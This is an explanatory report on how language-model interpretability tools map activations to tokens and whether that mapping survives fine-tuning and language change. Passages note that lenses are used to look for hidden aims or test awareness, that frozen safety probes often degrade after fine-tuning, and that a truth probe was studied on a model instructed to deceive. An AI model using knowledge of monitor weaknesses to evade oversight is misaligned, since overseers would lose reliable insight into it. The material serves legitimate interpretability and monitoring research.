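# How stable are the links between a language model's internal activations and its output tokens, after fine-tuning and across languages?

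## How a language model turns activations into tokens

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives every token in that vocabulary a probability of coming next. To do this, its layers transform long vectors of numbers, called activations, step by step. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these vectors represent, often by translating them into words from the model's vocabulary. This translation relies on a link between a direction in the activations and an output token. The link is formed in training, and further training can change it. The translation may also work less well in languages other than the one it was designed for.

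### From prompt to prediction

A tokeniser, a program separate from the network, splits a prompt such as "The capital of France is" into tokens (five here, if every word is in the vocabulary) and replaces each token with an index number. The network uses each number to look up a vector in a table called the embedding matrix. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. At this point the vector for "France" holds little information beyond the identity of the word.

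Most of what follows is addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the account that later work builds on. They treat the vector at each token position as a shared channel, the residual stream. Every layer of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, takes its input from this stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position by itself and often supplies stored facts. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the sum, which in simplified notation is

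$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here h_0 is the embedding, a_k and m_k are the vectors added by attention and the MLP in layer k, and h_ℓ is the activation (also called the "hidden state") after layer ℓ. In the example, the stream at the last position starts as the embedding of "is". Roughly, attention brings in information from "capital" and "France", MLPs add stored information about the pair, and h_L, the vector after the last layer, encodes the prediction. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) explains that the model uses only the final vector at the last position to choose the next token.

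Two operations turn that vector into scores. A final normalisation brings it to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned factor, so that the direction of h_L counts and its length hardly does. The unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, then produces one number per token. These numbers are the logits. The normalisation and W_U together form the output head. Last comes the softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole step in one line, with LN for the normalisation:

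$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a toy example with two-entry vectors and four possible tokens, each an action a customer-service agent could take. The logits are 2.5 for looking up an order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 per cent. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding ten to all four would not change them.

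### Why the last activation has to line up with the output head

Each token's logit is the dot product of the final hidden state, h_L, with that token's row of W_U, which *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) describes as the token's output vector. Dot products are large when two vectors point the same way, so for "Paris" to score highest, h_L has to point more towards the row for "Paris" than towards the row for "Lyon". Pretraining produces this alignment by adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the token that really came next, which the last activation can affect only through W_U.

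The activation at layer 10 of a 32-layer model passes through later layers before it reaches the unembedding matrix W_U, so training does not directly push it to match W_U. It only has to suit the matrices those layers use to read it. Layer 10 could store Paris in a direction that W_U would map to unrelated tokens, provided some later layer reads that direction and rewrites it.

Elhage and colleagues go further and argue that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If every activation h becomes Rh, for some rotation R, and every matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WRᵀ, then each layer receives exactly what it received before, because WRᵀRh = Wh. The matrices that write to the stream must be rotated too, and the argument leaves normalisation aside. The rotated model behaves just like the original, but the original W_U would give meaningless scores on the rotated activations. A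 model's behaviour alone therefore does not determine which direction stands for which token. Fine-tuning is a much milder change than an arbitrary rotation, because it starts from the base model's weights and therefore from its directions. This is the main reason to hope that a translation built for a base model will work on models fine-tuned from it.

The additive structure gives some reason to expect that W_U can partly read early activations as well. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until another layer removes it, so a contribution along the row for "Paris" can reach the output head directly. But Elhage and colleagues found that the embeddings and W_U mostly occupy a fairly small share of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other information. W_U also does not simply undo the embedding. In a model with no layers, the best W_U can do with the embedding of "Barack" is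 to predict the next word, "Obama".

Some models use the same matrix for the embedding and W_U, which is called weight tying, while others learn two separate matrices. In a tied model, any training that changes the input embeddings also changes W_U.

### What further training changes

Developers usually keep training a language model after pretraining. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as code and mathematics, and then on long documents. All later training is called post-training. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training took about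 nine.

Post-training in Olmo 3 has three steps, described here using the definitions in *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but applies it to prompts paired with good responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Unlike the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, it doesn't use a learned reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates answers and a fixed rule scores them, for instance by comparing the last number in an answer with a known solution.

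How much of the network moves is a separate choice. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, the output head included. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrices and learns a small correction to some of them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. For a square W with 4,096 rows, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. The user chooses which matrices to correct. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library recommends adapting all weight matrices, not only those in attention. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce weight matrices with very different structure.

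Full fine-tuning changes the output head, though perhaps not by much. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared versions of the open model Qwen3-14B before and after training on mathematics, and found that about 98 per cent of the head's parameters had changed, under both SFT and reinforcement learning. That count doesn't measure how far the parameters moved. The paper also reports almost equal total distances for the two methods, which is odd, since its SFT runs used a learning rate fifty times higher over a similar number of steps. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, gives a better sense of scale. After 200 steps of full fine-tuning on a 14-billion-parameter model, no weight had shifted by more than one per cent of the standard deviation in its matrix. Relative to its size, the output head had moved about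 two fifths as far as the attention and MLP matrices. In a LoRA run on a larger model, the head, the embeddings and the normalisation weights stayed identical to the base.

The fully fine-tuned model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.458 to 0.222 when it reasoned at length before answering, while a LoRA run at the same scale stayed at 0.467. Verma suspects that these shifts in the embeddings and the head, though small, caused the drop, but the comparison cannot establish this because full fine-tuning changed all the other matrices too. Leaving the head unchanged does not guarantee stability either, because an activation at layer 10 affects the tokens through all the layers above it, and LoRA alters those layers.

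Adapting a model to another language can involve any of these methods. Developers often begin with continued pretraining, which is next-token training on text in the new language that usually updates all the weights. SFT and DPO can follow, or account for much of the adaptation. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) covers models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that went through SFT and, in some recipes, DPO and merging, which combines the weights of several checkpoints. The adapted versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters outperform their base models on all 24 public Wolof tasks. Developers may also add tokens for the new language, which adds rows to W_U.

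### Why one word can be several tokens

The need for added tokens comes from how tokenisers are built. Most start from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge pairs that often occur together in a sample of text, until the vocabulary is full. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) explains that a string common in the sample becomes one token, a rare one stays in fragments, and a script that hardly appeared may be split into single bytes. The usual measure of this splitting is fertility, the number of tokens per word. Because the samples are mostly English, fertility tends to be lowest in English.

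*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measures the gap in token counts between languages by running translations of the same news sentences through current tokenisers and dividing each language's count by the English one. The figures below come from six tokenisers whose files are public.

| Language | Lowest ratio to English | Highest ratio to English |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.31 (Mistral Tekken) | 1.58 (Llama 3) |
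| Simplified Chinese | 0.95 (DeepSeek) | 1.40 (Mistral Tekken) |
| Hindi | 1.34 (Gemma 3) | 4.56 (Qwen3) |
| Khmer | 2.43 (Gemma 3) | 14.32 (Mistral Tekken) |

French takes more tokens partly because the French translations have 18 per cent more characters. The rest of the difference depends heavily on the tokeniser's training sample. Serval trained small tokenisers that differed only in their share of French text, and raising that share from zero to a quarter cut the ratio from about 1.8 to 1.17. Repairing an existing tokeniser is harder. Adding 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokeniser lowered its ratio only from 1.56 to 1.43.

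Low token ratios can also mislead. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Chinese takes a fifth as many tokens as English with the tokeniser of T5, an older Google model trained on four European languages. Some tokenisers, though not byte-level ones, replace any text they do not cover with a single "unknown" token, which is a more likely explanation than real efficiency. Câmara (2026) found in *Inherited Weights* that the tokeniser for Tucano, a Portuguese model, replaces as much as half of a text in non-Latin scripts this way.

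Tokenisation affects interpretability because W_U has a row for each token, so a word that the tokeniser splits has no row of its own. Suppose "butterfly" is one token and its Hindi equivalent takes four. An activation that leads to the English word can raise the logit of "butterfly" itself, while one that leads to the Hindi word raises the logit of a first fragment, which many other words may share or which may be part of a single character. A list of top-scoring tokens will therefore look clearer in English even if the two activations hold the same information. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) also points out that checkpoints from before and after post-training sometimes split identical strings differently. Anyone comparing such checkpoints position by position therefore has to check first that the positions match.

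### Why researchers reuse their tools

Lenses and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both build on this process. A lens turns an intermediate activation into a ranking of tokens, while an SAE splits it into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers have to fit all of these tools except the simplest lens to a particular model. An SAE is itself a neural network and typically covers a single layer, so the published collections have gaps. *RepBench* (2026), a project that looks for capabilities in internal activations, had ready-made SAEs of the desired size for only some layers of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT.

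The Jacobian lens, a recent design, takes less data to fit. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it and fitted it on a thousand prompts, and *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used one fitted on only a hundred sequences from Italian Wikipedia. That lens is still specific to one checkpoint of one Italian model, Minerva-7B-instruct. RepBench fitted a separate lens for each of its twelve checkpoints.

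Fitting a new lens for each fine-tuned model is often impractical, especially for an outside auditor who has a fine-tuned copy of a well-known model and a published lens for the original. Errors from reusing a lens can matter a great deal, because researchers already use the Jacobian lens to look for a model's unstated aims or signs that it has recognised a test. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) shows that results can depend heavily on which output head is attached to the reused lens. Dalton took a Jacobian lens for the base version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters and applied it, without refitting, to later checkpoints of the same model while they worked through additions. In 30 cases, picked because the carried digit mattered strongly to the working, Dalton checked how high the lens ranked that digit just before it appeared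 in the text. The median rank was 49,591 with the final checkpoint's own output head, but 2 with the base model's head on the same activations. Just before the result of the same step, the median ranks were 2 with the final checkpoint's head and 1 with the base model's.

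## What it means for a link between activation and token to stay the same

In Dalton's additions, swapping only the output head moved the carried digit from far down the lens's ranking to near the top. A ranking of tokens therefore depends on several parts of a model, and training can change each of them. Most readouts fit the formula that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives for the Jacobian lens:

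$$z = W_U \, \text{norm}(J h)$$

Here h is the activation at some layer, and J is a matrix that stands in for all the later layers. The output head (norm and W_U) turns the result into the logits z. The logit lens leaves J out. The tuned lens uses a learned matrix for J and adds a constant vector, while the Jacobian lens uses the average effect of the later layers over many prompts.

### Three parts that can move

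Training only the top few layers changes J but does not change the activation at layer 10 for a given text. Training only W_U, in a model that does not share it with the embedding, changes only the last step. Training only the first ten layers changes h but none of the later weights, though J may still shift a little because the average effect of nonlinear layers depends on the activations they receive.

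Ordinary fine-tuning usually moves all three. Let 0 mark the base model and 1 the fine-tuned one. Without the normalisation, the change in the scores splits exactly:

$$W_1J_1h_1 - W_0J_0h_0 = W_0J_0(h_1-h_0) + W_0(J_1-J_0)h_1 + (W_1-W_0)J_1h_1$$

The term with h₁ − h₀ is the part due to the activation, the term with J₁ − J₀ the part due to the later layers, and the term with W₁ − W₀ the part due to the head. The size of each part depends on the order in which one swaps the components, because their effects multiply. With the normalisation included, the parts no longer add up exactly, so in practice researchers swap one component at a time and recompute the ranking.

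A reused lens always mixes old and new parts. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced the tuned lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, and combined the base model's learned maps with the fine-tuned model's W_U. Dalton preferred the base head for comparing checkpoints, because with J₀ and W₀ fixed, any difference between two checkpoints comes from their activations. The carried digit had a median rank of 1.5 after SFT and 2 after preference training with the base head, but 1,136 and 33,643 with each checkpoint's own head. So the digit can still be read from the activations with the base model's lens and head, and the poor ranks come from combining an old J with a new head. Without a refitted lens, we don't know whether the final checkpoint's own J and head would rank the digit near the top.

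### Two small examples

Suppose a model has only two tokens. The row of W_U for token A is (1, 0) and the row for token B is (0, 1), and there is no J or normalisation. Fine-tuning moves an activation from (4, 3) to (3, 4). The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is

$$\frac{4\cdot3 + 3\cdot4}{5\cdot5} = 0.96$$

The score for A falls from 4 to 3, and the score for B rises from 3 to 4. The top token changes from A to B, and the probability of A falls from about 73 to 27 per cent.

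If both activations also have a third entry of 100, which both tokens' rows multiply by zero, the cosine rises above 0.9999 and the ranking still flips. Belrose and colleagues note that real activations often contain a few dimensions with very high variance. A few large entries can dominate a cosine in the same way. High cosines are also common after fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) measured values of at least 0.96 in a small Gemma model, but cosines that high don't rule out a change in the top tokens.

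Yet the link in this example has stayed the same, because the first entry still promotes A and the second still promotes B. The model's prediction has changed, and a readout built for the base model shows the change correctly.

In the second example, the output stays the same but the old readout fails. We rotate the activation (4, 3) by 90 degrees, to (−3, 4), and rotate the rows of the head with it, so that A's row becomes (0, 1) and B's becomes (−1, 0). The scores are still 4 for A and 3 for B. But the old head, applied to the new activation, gives −3 for A and 4 for B, so it wrongly ranks B above A. The cosine between the old and new activations is 0, although the model behaves the same as before.

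Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their rotation argument. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that the argument still holds with normalisation included. The proof covers models that use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length and so gives the same result whether the rotation comes before or after it. It also covers models with the older LayerNorm, once LayerNorm's other operations have been folded into the neighbouring matrices. To compress a model, SliceGPT rotates the activations so that the least important directions line up with single entries, then deletes those entries. This removed up to a quarter of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and kept 99 per cent of its performance on standard tasks. There would be no reason to expect a lens fitted on the original model to work on the compressed copy.

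Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved that if two models give identical scores on every input, a single invertible matrix converts one model's final activations into the other's, provided that the activations and heads use all the available dimensions. The matrix can stretch the activations as well as rotate them. The two models' final activations therefore hold the same linearly readable information, possibly in different directions. The theorem does not cover earlier layers.

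Nearly identical outputs guarantee much less about how two models' activations are related than identical outputs do. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they differ. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) constructed pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL divergence whose activations no linear map can match. They made the token vectors very long, so that both models put almost all probability on the top token. Then they rearranged which token vectors lie next to each other and moved the activations with them. Every input keeps its top token, and the rearrangement affects only tokens with almost no probability.

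*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), by the same group, shows that closeness in the logits does guarantee similar activations. KL divergence gives a guarantee only if every token has some minimum probability τ, and the bound multiplies the divergence by 4(log τ)²/τ. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ is at most 0.00001, which makes that factor more than 50 million. Fine-tuning is too mild a change to make such a rearrangement of the activations likely. Still, almost identical outputs do not by themselves guarantee that a lens made for the base model can read the fine-tuned model's activations.

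### Four claims about the same link

"The link survived fine-tuning" can mean at least four things. Take a concept that corresponds to a direction v in the base model's activations.

- Presence: a simple readout, newly trained on the fine-tuned model's activations, can still recover the concept.
- Direction: the readout trained on the base model can still recover it without retraining.
- Token: v still gives its highest scores to the same tokens, so W₁J₁v and W₀J₀v have the same top entries.
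- Cause: adding v to an activation, or removing it, still changes the output in the same way.

All four hold in the example where the top token flips. In the rotated model, only presence holds for the old directions. The direction (0, 1), which used to promote B, now promotes A, so adding it to raise B would have the opposite effect.

Fine-tuning can change the direction that represents a property in a model's activations without removing the information. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of two chat models to detect properties such as harmful requests or personal data in a prompt. Duan then froze the probes and tested them on updated versions of the models. After LoRA fine-tuning, 43 per cent of the tests showed a drop of at least 0.05 in AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After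 quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, only 2 per cent did. Where Duan retrained probes on the updated activations, they regained a median of 98 per cent of the lost performance, which shows that the information was still there.

How often the drop occurred also depended on the concept. Across all the updates combined, it appeared in 57 per cent of the tests for personal data and 8 per cent of those for a probe related to refusals. A single stability figure for a whole model would not show this difference between concepts.

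"The same direction" is ambiguous. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a vector added to an activation (a steering vector) and a vector used to read it (a probe) respond differently to a change of coordinates. Suppose training doubles the first entry of every activation and the later layers compensate. A steering vector (1, 1) must become (2, 1) to have the same effect, while a probe (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. The two vectors were identical and now have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Under a pure rotation, they would have stayed identical. Evidence that a probe's direction moved therefore does not show how far the matching steering direction moved.

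The largest gap is between a concept being present in the activations and its causing the output. Barez and colleagues explain that a probe can detect something merely correlated with the concept, and that later layers may never use what it detects. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a truth probe on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used an SAE to split the probe's direction into features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped the answer for 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many they removed. The figure was about 6 per cent for features that ranked high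 only for matching the probe, and 1 per cent for random features.

Dalton's addition experiments show a similar gap. Probes found the carry about equally well after SFT and after the last stage of training. But when Dalton copied in activations from a problem with the opposite carry, the model didn't give the answer that the changed carry should produce in any of 64 test pairs. This is weak evidence that the model ignores the carry, because the carry may be spread over more places than the experiment touched. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite case in image models that count objects. Swapping some parts of the middle layers changed the answer, although probes recovered little from those parts.

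Belrose and colleagues set a stricter causal test for a lens. Directions that strongly affect the lens's output should also strongly affect the model's output, and in the same way. For example, if a change to the activation doubles the probability of "dog" in the lens's output, it should have a similar effect on the model's output.

### What each measure can miss

Studies of stability mostly use the measures below, and each can mislead without some control.

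| Measure | What it can miss | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of old and new activations | Small turns that swap the top tokens, and rotations that do no harm | The same measure on unrelated prompts in one model |
| Rank of a chosen token | How close the scores are, and tokens that a lens ranks high for any activation | The token's rank on unrelated prompts |
| KL divergence between readouts | Changes among improbable tokens | A lens refitted on the new model |
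| SAE reconstruction error and loss recovered | Changes in what single features respond to or promote | An SAE refitted on the new model, and a second random seed on the old one |
| Recovery after refitting | Failure of the old readout, and refits flexible enough to match anything | Held-out examples and shuffled pairs |
| Success of an intervention | General damage to the model, and other routes to the same output | Random directions of equal size |

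KL divergence can be small even when an unlikely token becomes many times more likely. This matters for lenses in particular, because users often look for a concept that the model is not about to say. Suppose a token's probability in the readout rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand. It could climb thousands of places in the ranking, yet the divergence between the two readouts would be less than 0.0005 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Ranks do reflect such a change, but they don't show whether the second-ranked token is nearly tied with the first or far behind it. Reporting both KL divergence and ranks takes little extra work.

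Another difficulty is deciding which changes should not affect a measure. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that stretching the coordinates can change cosines without changing predictions. Yao and colleagues sorted common measures by which changes leave them unaffected. Applying the same rotation to both sets of activations preserves their cosines, but an arbitrary stretch changes them. Even a uniform change of scale alters reconstruction error. Canonical correlation analysis, which finds matching linear patterns in two sets of activations, gives the same result after any invertible linear map.

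A test for sameness can also be too tolerant. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), a measure that ignores every invertible linear map gives the same result for any two sets of activations once they have at least as many dimensions as examples. Refitting carries the same risk, because with 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 prompts, a linear map can usually turn one model's activations into another's perfectly, even if the two are unrelated. A good fit is informative only on prompts that weren't used to fit the map. Duan tested this when repairing stale probes with a map fitted on pairs of old and new activations. The map worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, while random rotations and maps fitted on shuffled pairs made the probes much worse.

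SAEs need another control because reconstruction error and loss recovered can both stay good while individual features change. Reconstruction error is the squared distance between an activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it. Loss recovered is the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, usually on a scale where deleting the activation counts as zero. Researchers therefore also match features between SAEs. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) computes the cosine between every pair of feature directions and counts a feature as matched if its best cosine is above 0.7.

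Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can learn different features even from the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, varying only the random seed, and found that just 30 per cent of the features were shared. The overlap depends heavily on dictionary size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92 per cent of features had a match across seeds with a dictionary of 512 features, but only 55 per cent did with one of 32,768. So if an SAE trained on a fine-tuned model shares 40 per cent of its features with the base model's SAE, fine-tuning may not have changed the features at all. Checking this requires training a second SAE on the base model with a different seed and measuring how many features it shares with the first.

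Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that vary between seeds contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that together they fall within the same few dimensions across seeds. Comparing those dimensions may therefore show stability that comparing features one by one misses.

The effect of an intervention depends on the size of the change as well as its direction. Yao and colleagues note that activations grow longer through the layers, so adding a vector of fixed length disturbs early layers more than later ones. If fine-tuning changes the length of a model's activations, the same vector may also disturb the fine-tuned model by a different amount than the original. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, which shows that the flipped answers did not come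 from a broken model. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong layer or position.

### When the language changes and the weights do not

English and French prompts pass through the same weights, so W_U is the same for both. The activations differ because the inputs do. J can also differ if it is averaged over text, since nonlinear layers may have a different average effect on French than on English. The target tokens change too, so different rows of W_U matter.

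The concept of water, for example, is present in French activations if a probe trained on French text can detect it. It lies in the same direction as in English if a probe trained only on English text also works on French. The English direction has a causal effect in French if adding it to the activations makes a French continuation more likely to mention "eau".

With J and W_U fixed, a given direction promotes the same tokens whatever the prompt's language, so finding the same list in two languages is not evidence of a stable link. A better test is whether the direction promotes both "water" and "eau" or only one of them. In a toy example, activations have three entries, one each for water, English and French. The row for "water" is (1, 1, 0) and the row for "eau" is (1, 0, 1). An English activation (2, 1, 0) gives "water" 3 and "eau" 2, and a French activation (2, 0, 1) gives the reverse.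 The concept has the same direction in both languages and raises both words equally, while the language entries determine which word scores higher.

At a middle layer, the language entries might still be zero. An activation of (2, 0, 0) gives the English and French words the same score, and if the row for "water" had a slightly larger first entry, the lens would rank the English word first on a French prompt. An English word at the top of a lens's list therefore does not by itself show that the model has translated the prompt into English.

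The measures also need adjusting for comparisons across languages. Translations rarely have the same number of tokens, so computing a cosine requires choosing which positions to compare, such as the last token of each sentence. Two English paraphrases are a sensible baseline, because their activations differ too. KL divergence between an English and a French readout can be large even when the concept is identical, because the probability is on different words. Adding up the probabilities of a word and its translations helps, though less so when the tokeniser splits one of them into fragments. For lenses with a fitted J, fitting a second lens to the same model using French text is the equivalent of refitting after fine-tuning. If the concept appears in the new lens's readout but not in the English one's, the French activations contain the information and the English-fitted J maps them incorrectly.

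## Reading tokens from intermediate layers: the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens differ in what they substitute for the layers between an activation and the output head, which affects what their token lists mean. For the same activation, a tuned lens may list the answer the model is about to give, while a Jacobian lens may list an intermediate step toward that answer that the model doesn't output.

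### The logit lens

The logit lens dates from nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post about OpenAI's GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues derive it from the additive structure of the residual stream. If layer k adds an update F_k, the model's logits are

$$z = W_U \, \text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big)$$

Setting all the later updates to zero gives the logit lens:

$$z_\ell = W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

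The logit lens requires no fitting, and reading one activation takes a single matrix multiplication. But it relies on the assumption that layer ℓ stores tokens in the same directions that the final layer uses.

The architecture doesn't guarantee this, but nostalgebraist gave a reason, besides the residual stream's additive structure, why it might roughly hold. Training usually includes weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights and so favours many small changes over one large one. For example, the squares of ten steps of size 1 sum to 10, while the square of one step of size 10 is 100.

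The results made sense in GPT-2, where the earliest layers gave nonsense or simple guesses and later layers refined them. After "model with 175", intermediate layers ranked "million" first. After "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" and finally "oregressive" (as in "autoregressive"). But in a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" ranked low until the last few layers. GPT-2 must have kept the word somewhere to copy it, perhaps at an earlier position in the text.

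The lens did much worse on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and the small OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token itself rather than a guess at the next token. In GPT-2, the readouts had almost never looked like the input.

Even where the logit lens seems to work, it systematically favours some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the final layer. An unbiased lens would give the same averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two sets of averages was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits. A token near the top of a logit-lens list may therefore be there because the lens ranks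 it high on any prompt.

The logit lens also tends to pick up answers late. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested it on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model, using prompts with one-token answers, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". In layers 0 to 15, the lens never ranked the right answer first in any of the five kinds of task. Accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. But when Billa trained a small neural network to correct the activations before they reached the output head, accuracy on the sequence prompts was 91 per cent at layer 5.

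That doesn't prove that Gemma had worked out the answer by layer 5. A nonlinear network can learn that Thursday follows Wednesday, and Barez and colleagues warn that complex probes may compute a property instead of finding it. Billa's steering experiments are easier to interpret. They added a direction for "Paris" to prompts whose answer was London. The completions changed to Paris when the direction was added at the layer chosen using the logit lens, but didn't change when it was added at the middle layer. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the lens's best accuracy predicted how far steering could raise an answer's probability, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. So the logit lens is a good test of whether a direction already lines up with the output head, but it misses information that later layers still have to convert.

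### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct two faults of the logit lens. Later layers may add something far from zero on average, so replacing their updates with zero can give the output head an input unlike any it normally receives. Activations at different layers also vary in different directions, and these patterns drift apart as the distance between the layers grows. The tuned lens has a learned vector for the first problem and a learned matrix for the second:

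$$z_\ell = W_U \, \text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Fitting leaves the model itself unchanged. For each stretch of text, one compares the lens's distribution p_ℓ with the model's final distribution p and adjusts A and b to reduce the average divergence:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\ell)\big]$$

Belrose and colleagues started from the logit lens, with A as the identity matrix, and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million in all. For activations with 4,096 entries, A has nearly 17 million numbers per layer. Learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer instead would require about a billion numbers per layer for a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. They found that such matrices also took longer to train and often gave worse predictions.

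"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" found that the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and better at predicting the next token in all the models tested. On a passage from the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need", the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, but the logit lens didn't. The paper also identified the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens's output. Removing these directions from the model's activations tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, which suggests that the lens relies on information that the model uses.

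The main objection to the tuned lens is that it is trained to match the model's final prediction, which can differ from what a middle layer holds. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, uses an unfinished sentence that the model should complete with the number of legs a web-spinning animal has. The model has to work out that the animal is a spider before it can give the answer, "8". Suppose that a middle layer holds "spider" and has not yet retrieved the number. The loss is then lower if the lens's learned map A turns the spider direction into "8" than if it turns it into "spider". Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead to the output on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, and they considered it less useful than even the logit lens for inspecting such steps.

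A linear map can skip only some of the later layers' computation. In Billa's tests, answers appeared just two to five layers earlier with a tuned lens than with the logit lens. Skipping ahead isn't a fault if the goal is to find out when a model's final prediction becomes readable.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens starts from a small change δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The later layers carry this change to the final activation at the same position and, through attention, at every later position t′. If δ is small enough, the effect is close to linear:

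$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \, \delta$$

The fraction is the Jacobian, a square matrix of slopes that gives the effect of each entry of the activation on each entry of the final one. Its values depend on the prompt x and on both positions, which the notation K_x(t, t′) makes explicit. The matrix J in the lens's formula is the average of all these Jacobians:

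$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; t \le t'}\big[K_x(t, t')\big]$$

Gurnee and colleagues average over prompts to separate a general tendency to say a word from effects specific to one prompt. Including later positions matters because a model may represent a concept at one position and output the word for it several words later, or never.

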